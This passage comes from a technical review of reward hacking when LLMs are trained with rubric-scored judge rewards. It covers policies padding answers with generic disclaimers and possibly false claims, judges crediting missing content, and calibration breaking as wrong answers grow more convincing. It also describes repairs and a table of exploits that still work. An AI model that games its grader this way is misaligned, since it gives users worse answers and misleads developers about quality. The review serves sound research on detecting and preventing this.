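| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Recommends rest and explains why | "Get plenty of rest." |
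| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | Says the drug is unsafe in pregnancy | "Ask your doctor before taking any medicine." |
| Accepts a related idea or the general topic | 29.4% | Says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass | "Pregnancy causes many changes in the blood." |

The first mistake was the most common even though the grading prompt told judges to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Similarly, Zhou's judge kept accepting wrong answers even when told to reject any answer it was unsure about.

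GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mistakes fell into each category in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the answers the judge already misgraded, rather than new kinds of answers that exploit it. If so, auditing the judge on the starting model's answers, as in Lyu and colleagues' work on exposure, would have revealed its main weaknesses in advance. But the categories are broad, so a new kind of exploit could still fall within one of them.

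*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) shows that judges can give credit for a criterion even after the content that meets it has been removed. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 rollouts that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases, only 11 points more, and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%.

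In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy's answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. A remark like that fits many prompts, so a policy can learn it quickly.

Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B against each of the two judges. The reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell. Wang and colleagues injected biases into a rubric judge, but here the judge's own mistakes were enough to make the scores diverge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly measures the problem by counting criteria that the training judge marks as met and a stronger judge from another model family marks as unmet.

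### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They call it the self-internalization gap, and calculate it in three steps:

1. Show the policy a prompt together with its rubric and sample ten answers.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers when it sees the rubric, and again when it sees only the prompt.
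3. Subtract the first average from the second, and average the result over 300 prompts.

Suppose the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, so the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in its prompt. A gap closer to zero means that the policy now writes much the same way without the rubric as it would with it.

The gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 in all four runs. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will correlate anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end, even when the panel's score had already started to fall.

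In the weak-judge runs, the panel's scores for the answers written with the rubric stayed high and stable, which suggests that any narrowing of the gap there did not come from those answers getting worse.

Using the measure to decide when to stop training would have improved the panel's score only slightly in these runs. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three policy sizes, stopping where the gap peaked gave a panel score at most 0.13 points (out of 100) below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping where the training reward peaked gave a score 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best.

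It also can't detect a rubric failure, since it only measures how far the policy has learned the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end while the answers got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

### Better by the rubric, worse overall

To look for rubric failures, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model with the trained one on 500 prompts from that run. The three panel models judged the answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. Of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, 304 showed this reversal.

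The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so differences between judges can't explain the reversal. The 1-to-7 ratings they gave without the rubric show what changed.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

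The instructions may partly explain the size of the reversal. In the prompt without a rubric, the judges had to rate conciseness separately before giving an overall rating, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions, though sensible, aren't neutral between the two models. A plainer prompt might have given a figure below 78.4%. Also, no human readers compared the answers.

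A stronger training judge reduced the drop in overall quality but did not eliminate it. On medical prompts, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. On science prompts, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one (these figures come from a slightly different comparison than the table). Even in the best of the four runs, which used science prompts and the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

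### Why the checklist favours longer answers

LLM judges with rubrics can resist keyword stuffing, the crude trick of repeating a word to pass a check that counts words. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives the example of a restaurant review that must contain "delicious" at least five times. Mindless repetition passes a keyword rule, but a rubric can also require the review to be coherent and informative.

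A model can raise its rubric score by packing its answer with statements that some criterion might ask for. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the answer to be free of errors or to avoid something. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

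Under the formula, the policy can raise its expected score by adding a sentence that might be false. Suppose a rubric has a total weight of 50, including 2 points for containing no false statements. The policy can add a sentence that has a 20% chance of meeting a new criterion worth 4 points and a 30% chance of being false. If the answer has been accurate so far, the sentence gains 0.8 points on average from the new criterion and loses 0.6 from the accuracy criterion, for a net gain of 0.2. If the answer already contains a mistake, the 2 accuracy points are already lost, so the expected gain is the full 0.8. This assumes that the judge notices false statements.

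The medical policy trained on the strong judge changed much as this calculation predicts. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the other criteria, down from 51.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. "Consult a healthcare provider" fits almost any medical question, so the policy can learn to add it to nearly every answer.

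As answers to a given prompt got longer during training, they met more presence criteria (correlation 0.53), but length had no such relationship with the other criteria. Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. The additional false claims seem to come mainly from answers making more claims overall.

These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric. HealthBench is a partial comparison, since only 76.1% of its weight rewards presence. On its prompts, the same training lowered overall quality by 0.24 points instead of 1.02, but the questions and rubric writers also differed.

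### Length as a symptom

Benchmark designers already treat length as a problem. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional applies a length correction, as *MDIA* (2026) reports. For an answer of *ℓ* characters, the score on a 0-to-1 scale becomes

adjusted score = score − *c*(*ℓ* − 2,000)

with *c* = 0.0000294. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses a larger value, 0.0000784, for the harder part of the original HealthBench. There, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and lost about 16 points out of 100, while those of GPT-5.6-sol averaged 1,700 and gained about 2.

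*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) seems to contradict the link between length and reward. It reports correlations no larger than 0.08 in either direction between an answer's length and its HealthBench score. But those correlations compare answers to different prompts, and hard prompts may get long answers and low scores, which would hide the effect. Mahmoud and colleagues' correlation follows the same prompts through training. Average lengths also varied much less in the *Rubrics* paper, from 1,157 to 1,700 characters.

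In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training with human-written rubrics shortened the final answers from 683 tokens to 425, so rubric rewards don't always produce longer answers. The paper points out that a model can take shortcuts in short answers too.

High rubric scores don't require long answers. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy without a judge by making it match the word probabilities of a copy of the starting model that could read the rubric. This raised medical rubric scores by 6.1 points on average, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With the 7B Qwen-2.5 model, it reached its best score with answers roughly half as long as GRPO's. So most of the extra text under GRPO wasn't needed to satisfy the rubric.

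However, shortening the answers may not make them better, because a short answer can still be written to satisfy the checklist. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a variant of rubric training produced answers that were 42% shorter but no more appropriate.

### What rubrics improve on

Even with all these problems, a rubric can work better than a plain rating, where the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 without criteria. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two by training a Qwen2.5-7B policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In relative terms, the best rubric method beat plain ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

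In a further experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on another 1,000.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Plain rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone gave much of the gain over a plain rating, and adding a rubric based on that reference gained another 4.2 points. In all three rubric rows, the judge reads the criteria and then gives one overall score. This method did better overall than the weighted-sum formula at the start of this section. A judge that gives an overall score can fail an answer for a dangerous dose, whatever else the answer gets right.

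GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to fool it would have appeared to improve. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a policy on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and it still finished above its starting score when GPT-4.1 did the grading.

HealthBench scores answers with a rubric, so it can't reveal a rubric failure. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare answers to HealthBench prompts from a model before and after training. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 57% when it didn't. *RubricHub* reports that a 14B model trained on its rubrics scored 69.3 on HealthBench and beat GPT-5. That may be a real achievement, but the score alone doesn't show whether readers would prefer the smaller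 model's answers.

GPQA-Diamond is a better check because its answers are fixed, so a lenient judge or an incomplete rubric can't raise the score. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* also reports gains over the starting model on GPQA and on two sets of maths problems. These results suggest that rubric rewards can produce real improvement. But a multiple-choice test can't detect the problems Mahmoud and colleagues found in long answers, which were padding, needless disclaimers and false claims.

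The two studies also have different baselines. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric training with training on plain ratings, while Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with no further training. Both can be right if training on plain ratings does more damage than rubric training. To find out, someone would have to train one policy on each kind of reward and ask people to compare the answers without showing them a rubric.

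## Changing the rubric or its scoring to resist exploitation

Most training rubrics stay the same throughout a run, so a policy that learns a trick can keep earning reward from it. Most also add up points across criteria, so a policy can make up for a serious omission with easy points elsewhere. Judges also give credit for content that isn't there, bad answers can meet every criterion, and the best answers often get the same score. Researchers have proposed a fix for each of these weaknesses. A fix may remove the error that a policy exploits, or it may only make the error slower or harder to find.

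### Scoring a random part of the checklist

Generic criteria such as "well-organized" let a policy raise its reward on many prompts with the same habit. *Rubric Dropout* tries to disrupt such habits by leaving a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every training step, while keeping at least three. It scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

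This doesn't make a trick less rewarding on average. Suppose one rollout leads its group's average by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 4 because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both leads average 2, but the first is always either 4 or 0, while the second is between 1 and 3 in seven steps out of eight.

So dropout adds noise, and it adds most to rollouts that depend on one criterion. With a dropout rate of *f*, the variance it adds to a rollout's lead is

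*f*(1 − *f*) × (*w*₁²δ₁² + *w*₂²δ₂² + … + *w*ₖ²δₖ²)

where *w* is a criterion's weight and δ is the difference between the rollout's verdict on it and the group's average verdict. *Rubric Dropout* offers this only as an intuition for why exploitation might slow down, partly because GRPO then divides by a standard deviation that also changes with the criteria.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to prompts from HealthBench-Hard (medical) and ResearchQA (science). The table shows the average of Sonnet's scores over steps 400 to 600.

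| Criteria dropped | Medical, 8B | Medical, 4B | Medical, 1.7B | Science, 8B | Science, 4B | Science, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 23.2 | 16.3 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 34.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 23.9 | 18.0 | 56.8 | 47.0 | 36.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 26.2 | 16.3 | 57.4 | 43.7 | 37.8 |

The medical gains may be due to chance. A second run of the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout scored 23.1, down from 26.2 in the first and no better than training without dropout. Nearly all the other figures come from single runs. The 8B science gain of 7 points is less likely to be due to chance.

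Even for the 8B science policies, dropout only slowed the decline. All three policies peaked near step 200. By step 600, the score had fallen 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The advantage lasted through two passes over the training prompts.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria contain the same requirement, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes that requirement only 12.5% of the time. For example, one medical rubric has three criteria about an elbow injury becoming rare after age five. Dropping similar criteria together raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, only one setting had two runs of each method, and in the earlier pair, dropping similar criteria together led to lower scores than dropping criteria individually.

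Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from a different model family than the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and it graded with rubrics that share no criteria with the training rubrics. It is therefore unlikely to share all of the training judge's mistakes. But it still graded with checklists, so it could reward padding that scores well on most checklists.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the points add up. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's total weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also rewrites each group as one description with a failure clause, which names something that fails the whole group. For a prompt about a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it sorted 32 criteria into four groups. The group about recognising an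 emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

In the earlier sodium bicarbonate example, the answer with the dangerous dose scored 11 of 23 points and the safe answer 10. Suppose one group contains the correct dose, the reason for it and the warning about risk (10 points), and another contains the formula, the calculation and the patient's values (13 points). The safe answer still gets 10, but the dangerous one gets 0 because it completes neither group. But if a lenient judge credits the dangerous answer's calculation, that answer completes the second group and wins 13 to 10. Grouping stops easy points from offsetting a critical mistake within a group, but not between groups.

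Grouping also changes how much reward the policy gains from meeting an easy criterion. In a group of five, meeting the easy one earns the group's weight only if the policy also meets the other four. If the policy meets those four independently, the chance of meeting them all is about 6% when it meets each one half the time and about 66% when it meets each one 90% of the time.

The paper measured these incentives before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. The table shows the average change in reward on a 100-point scale. Paraphrasing an answer changed its reward by about one point.

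| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Deleting the key advice still lowers the score very little. One likely reason is that many groups had already failed, so the answer had no points left to lose in those groups.

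In the training experiments, Doubao-mini supplied the reward and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the final answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's rubrics for individual prompts. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear rather than buried in text. The figures for trained models are averages over three runs of a 4B policy.

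| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up the points caused part of the loss. Asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as the rewritten groups and needed no preparation. In science, however, the rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the two methods that kept the original wording recovered at most 3.2.

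Under the grouped reward, appropriateness declined more slowly and by less. In a repeat of the medical runs, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps under the weighted sum, but only to 50.3 under the grouped reward. By step 300, it was 23.8 under the weighted sum and 35.3 under the grouped reward. The grouped policy's answers still grew from 3,000 to 9,800 characters, because extra material could complete more groups. A moderate penalty for drifting from the starting model raised the grouped policy's appropriateness to 48.0, with coverage of 30.5. With the same penalty, the weighted-sum policy scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage.

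DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which graded the answers, is not from the training judge's family, but it also wrote the groups. That overlap probably doesn't explain the gain, because having another model write the groups changed appropriateness by less than two points in one run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

Judges given no rubric disagreed about whether the grouped policy had improved. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to the grouped policy in 80% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 33%. Both preferred the untrained model more often when comparing it with the weighted-sum policy (94% and 66%).

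*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) records which criteria depend on others. For instance, an explanation of why a dose is low should earn little credit if the answer recommends the wrong dose. The paper reports better results than with a flat sum or a strict all-or-nothing rule, but a person or model has to identify the dependencies.

### Credit only for what the answer contains

Grouping doesn't help if the judge credits every criterion in a group wrongly. Fan and Yoon had found that judges usually kept giving credit after the required content was gone. Their repair, MetaRubric, asks the judge for three scores per criterion:

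- satisfaction: whether the answer correctly meets the requirement
- coverage: whether the required information or action is there at all
- support: whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up

The criterion's credit is the lowest of the three scores. An answer that states the wrong sample size may score well on coverage but gets little credit because it fails on satisfaction. Unsupported claims elsewhere in the answer can also cap the total reward, and padding lowers it.

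All three scores come from the same judge, so they may share an error. GPT-5.4-mini still gave credit in 69.8% of the deletion tests. If each score missed deletions at that rate, all three would miss a deletion 34% of the time if their errors were independent, and 69.8% of the time if they always missed the same ones. MetaRubric therefore adds a check that uses no judge. A small model reads only the policy's answer and uses it to answer multiple-choice questions about facts the answer should contain. The small model's accuracy counts towards the reward.

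MetaRubric also revises the rubric during training. After each stage, it gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often and may reword one unclear criterion. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a new wording only if the wording improves agreement with reference judgments on 20 held-out cases and a separate review finds that the requirement is unchanged.

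PubMedQA is the best check on the result because its biomedical questions have fixed answers of yes, no or maybe, so no judge can inflate the score.

| Policy | GRPO | Best other training algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

MetaRubric's gains over plain GRPO are large, but other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of it. That is a difference of one to nine questions on this 500-question test, and each result comes from a single run.

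On HealthBench-Hard, the 4B policy's accuracy score was 13.0 when trained with MetaRubric, compared with 10.6 with plain GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered MetaRubric's score by 1.2 points, and freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. The answers were graded by GPT-5.5, which is stronger than the training judge, GPT-5.4-mini, but belongs to the same family and could share its errors.

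The revisions had to continue throughout training. When Fan and Yoon trained a new 4B policy on the final rubric from the start, it scored only 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. The final rubric had been adapted to the mistakes one policy made late in training, so it may have been poorly suited to a policy still making early ones. If that's right, a developer can't repair a rubric once and reuse it. MetaRubric also needs reference answers for its multiple-choice questions and a copy of every prompt with one relevant fact changed.

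### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for exploits before the policy does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, repeat these steps for up to seven rounds per prompt:

1. An attacking model writes a bad answer that should meet every criterion, and describes what is wrong with it.
2. A verifier checks that the answer really gets full marks.
3. A quality judge that can't see the rubric confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
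4. A repair model revises the rubric.
5. The verifier checks that the bad answer now fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the other requirements are intact.

One rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the repair added a criterion for the city's location. The rubrics hardly grew overall, and on one benchmark the average number of criteria rose from 4.4 to 4.7.

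The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired ones. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing out the bad answers.

Yang and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 user requests. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other automatically written rubrics. A 7B policy trained with their rubrics scored slightly below the strongest alternative on AlpacaEval (39.6 against 40.0) but came out ahead after correction for answer length (33.6 against 31.9). This suggests that the repair reduced the incentive to pad answers. The evidence is indirect because the study didn't track the gap between reward and quality during training. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reward and GPT-4.1 graded the results, so the evaluator could easily make the same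 errors as the training judge.

The repair removes the flaws that the attacking model finds, but that model is separate from the policy and may stop finding flaws while the policy can still exploit some. It also searches only for bad answers that get full marks, but in GRPO a bad answer that meets eight of ten criteria still gets reinforced if better answers in its group meet only seven.

The quality judge is another weak point, because a false alarm can add a bad criterion and a missed flaw stays in the rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) shows how much the results of such checks can vary. It tests generated rubrics on impossible tasks, where an honest answer should outscore a bluff. On 45 of these tasks, even the best generator's rubrics were exploitable 36% of the time, while rubrics that followed a list of permitted and prohibited claims were never exploitable. But the measured rate for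 one generator was 33%, 76% or 67% depending on how the researchers verified success, even though the rubrics, attacks and scores stayed the same.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can separate bad answers from good ones and still fail late in training, when most answers are good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest-scoring answers do most of the damage. If training maximizes reward minus a penalty β for drifting from the starting policy, the ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

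exp(reward / β)

and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top-scoring tenth of its answers will make up 15% of the trained policy's answers if β is 1, and 63% if β is 0.1. In the second case, the bottom half will make up less than 1%. It then hardly matters whether the judge ranks bad answers correctly, but a bad answer that it places in the top tenth becomes common.

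Zhang and colleagues therefore build rubrics from strong answers. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric, scores a pool of answers from other models, and compares the two highest-scoring answers. It then adds or revises criteria to capture the difference, and repeats the process. In one medical case, two strong answers were tied until a new criterion required stating that urgent imaging was needed.

They trained an 8B base model with these rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

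| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Correct choice between two strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined on one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined on four varied pairs from strong models | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

The last column counts ties as wrong, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean the rubric does worse than chance. But even the refined rubrics fail to pick the better of two strong answers about half the time, and the paper argues that errors on strong answers matter most. In longer runs, quality still declined, though much later than with the first rubrics.

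GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, and GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reward. Zhang and colleagues used the same model to write rubrics and judge win rates so that differences between models' preferences wouldn't confuse the comparison. The result shows that the policy moved closer to GPT-4.1's preferences, but adopting GPT-4.1's errors would also count as improvement. Scores on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also rose, from 30.0 to 35.1.

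The refinements may also worsen the checklist's bias towards longer answers. The most common kind, 17% of them, required answers to state or justify something explicitly, while only 7% added penalties or prohibitions.

### What the policy can still exploit

Only the random subsets leave every exploit earning as much reward on average as before. The other repairs remove some exploits, but each leaves others that a policy could find.

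| Repair | What no longer earns reward | What still does | What the repair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsets | nothing, on average | any flaw in the rubric or judge | only the original rubric |
| Grouped criteria | easy items in a group that fails | extra material that completes another group | a strong model, once per prompt |
| MetaRubric | missing content that the judge notices | missing content that all its checks overlook | reference answers, altered prompts and continual revision |
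| Attack and repair | the bad answers that the attacker found | undiscovered flaws and bad answers with high partial scores | several rounds of model calls per prompt |
| Comparing strong answers | weaknesses that the new criteria name | differences that no criterion names | answers from stronger models |

Combining repairs could close some of these gaps. For example, a developer could attack a grouped rubric before training and count any bad answer that outscores a good one as a successful attack, even if it doesn't get full marks. Random subsets are harder to combine with grouping, because a rubric with two to five groups has few, if any, to drop if at least three must remain. The dropped group may also contain the critical decision.

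## Calibrated scores when the policy changes

Calibration corrects a judge's scores without changing the judge or its instructions. The aim is for about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 to be right. This may take only a hundred or so labelled answers. But those answers come from particular models at one moment, and training then changes the policy.

### Fitting the map

The usual method, Platt scaling, has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and works in log-odds:

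log-odds of the calibrated score = *a* × log-odds of the judge's score + *b*

If *a* is below 1, the map pulls extreme scores towards the middle. A negative *b* lowers every score. The developer labels some answers as right or wrong and chooses the *a* and *b* that make those labels most likely.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) fitted this map on 1,024 labelled maths answers. One judge was a 27B model whose raw score was the probability it gave to the option "correct". The fit for this judge gave *a* = 0.72 and *b* = −0.80. A raw score of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20, so its calibrated log-odds are 0.72 × 2.20 − 0.80 = 0.78, which is a score of 0.69.

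Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores are from being true probabilities. Calculating it starts with sorting the answers by score into bins, usually ten. ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a judge gives 60 answers a score of 0.9, and 75% of them are right. It gives another 40 answers a score of 0.2, and 20% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

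A score can have a low ECE and still be useless as a reward. If half of all answers are right, a judge that gives every answer 0.5 has an ECE of zero but provides no training signal for GRPO.

A judge can look much better than that and still be useless. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the policy gets 90% of its answers right on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones. A judge that recognises only the difficulty of the prompt gives 0.9 to every answer on an easy prompt and 0.1 to every answer on a hard one. Its ECE is zero, and its AUC, the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one (with ties counting half), is 0.90. But GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and the judge gives all of those the same score, so every advantage is zero. Researchers usually report calibration over many prompts at once, which can miss this problem.

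### One judge, two policies

Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 45 right and 10 wrong, so an accepted answer is right 82% of the time. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, until the judge accepts 80% of them. It now accepts 45 right and 40 wrong, so an accepted answer is right only 53% of the time. The judge and the calibration map haven't changed, but a calibrated score of 0.82 for accepted answers is now 0.29 too high.

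Calibration also breaks when the policy's accuracy changes but the judge's error rates stay the same. In this table, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers throughout.

| Policy's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 50% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 17% | 20% | 48% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 95% | 33% |

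A change in accuracy alone is easy to correct for. By Bayes' rule, *b* must shift by the change in the log-odds of the policy's accuracy, while *a* can stay the same. A drop in accuracy from 50% to 17% lowers the log-odds by 1.59, which turns a score of 0.82 into 0.48, as in the table. When the policy learns to write more convincing wrong answers, the developer can't calculate the correction this way, because they don't know how much the judge's error rates have changed.

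Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers to measure the error that results when a judge is calibrated on an unrepresentative sample. The first answer was better in about half of the pairs. Their estimates were 0.14 too low when they calibrated the judge on a sample in which the first answer was better only 30% of the time, and 0.14 too high when that share was 70%.

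A judge's error rates can also change when no model is trained against it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a judge without a reference answer accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% from strong ones, about the same rise as in the example above. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained nine judges on maths answers from older, weaker models. All nine were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for this kind of decline, in which the judge stays fixed and the cases change.

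### What the map can and cannot change

As long as *a* is positive, the map keeps scores in the same order, so best-of-N picks the same answer to a prompt before and after calibration. Suppose a judge gives 0.90 to a wrong answer with neat headings and 0.70 to a plain right answer. The fit for the 27B judge turns these scores into 0.69 and 0.45, and training still favours the wrong answer. Calibration therefore can't remove a preference for a bad feature, however many labels the developer collects.

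If the judge only accepts or rejects, calibration has no effect on standard GRPO. In the example, calibration would change the reward from 1 to 0.82 for acceptance and from 0 to 0.11 for rejection. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the same advantages with either pair of rewards.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and in those versions the calibration map changes the size of the updates. Once the judge accepts 80% of wrong answers, refitting the map would set the reward at 0.53 for accepted answers and 0.33 for rejected ones. The difference would fall from 0.71 to 0.20, making the updates less than a third as large. Smaller updates are sensible because the judge's verdicts now carry little information. But the updates keep the same direction, so the policy still learns the exploit, only more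 slowly.

Calibrated scores also mean the same thing on different prompts. A developer can use them to choose the best training examples from a large collection, drop prompts that the policy has mastered, and estimate accuracy from the average reward. GRPO itself makes little use of this comparability because it subtracts each group's mean reward.

A calibration map that uses more than the judge score can change the ranking. Landesberg and Narayan added answer length, so two answers with the same judge score could get different calibrated scores. This raised the share of policy pairs they ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%. But such a map corrects only the biases that the developer thinks to measure. A policy could also exploit the new map during training, for example by cutting useful detail if the map favours short answers.

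### An audit of five policies

Landesberg and Narayan also tested whether a map fitted on one policy works for others. They had five policies answer the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored every answer, and GPT-5 supplied the labels at about 16 times the cost. They fitted the map on answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and compared the calibrated scores with GPT-5's labels for each of the other policies.

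The map carried over to three policies: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, and a larger Llama model. It failed on a policy instructed to give unhelpful, confusing answers, where the calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on a 0-to-1 scale. The prompts were the same for all five policies, so a developer who checked only for new kinds of prompts would have missed the problem.

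The unhelpful policy still ranked last, so a developer choosing between the five would have made the right choice. The same error matters more in training, where it can reward the policy for writing bad answers.

GPT-5 is also an LLM judge, so the 0.31 doesn't include any errors it shares with GPT-4.1-nano. The unhelpful policy also hadn't been trained against the judge. Its answers were bad on purpose, while a policy in training produces the kinds of bad answers that the judge has already rewarded. The audit therefore shows that changing the policy can break calibration, but not how badly a training run would break it.

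### Calibrated at the start, fooled later

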